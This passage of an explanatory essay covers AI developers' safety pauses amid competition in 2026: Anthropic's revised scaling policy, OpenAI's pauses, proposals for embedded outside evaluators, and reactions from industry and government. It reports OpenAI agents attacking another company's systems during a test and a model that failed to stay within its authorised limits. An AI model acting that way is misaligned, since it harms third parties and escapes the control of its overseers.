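Developers' actions in 2026 suggest that competition strongly influences their safety decisions but isn't the only influence. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before it develops more capable systems. It had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, a condition that depends on its rivals' progress rather than its own budget.

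OpenAI, however, stopped some of its work several times without waiting for its rivals. After its agents attacked another company's systems during a test in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

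So a leading company can pause during a race, at least for a while. But OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong, and a system that fails publicly is also bad for business. These decisions are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a danger were only theoretical and a rival were about to overtake it.

Bostrom thinks a pause by a front-runner is the least troublesome kind, since it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. That also means it can't last long when leads are only a few months. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but he fears it might push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. Chips would keep improving during the pause, which could make progress more sudden and dangerous once it ended.

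Amodei tried to address the competition directly in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

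Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

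In the example of the two developers, evaluators would be most useful if both companies already prefer to test and only doubt each other. Evaluators working inside both companies could confirm to each that the other was keeping its word. They would do little to restrain a developer that wants the lead for its own sake, and they could tell neither company anything about a rival abroad that hadn't let them in.
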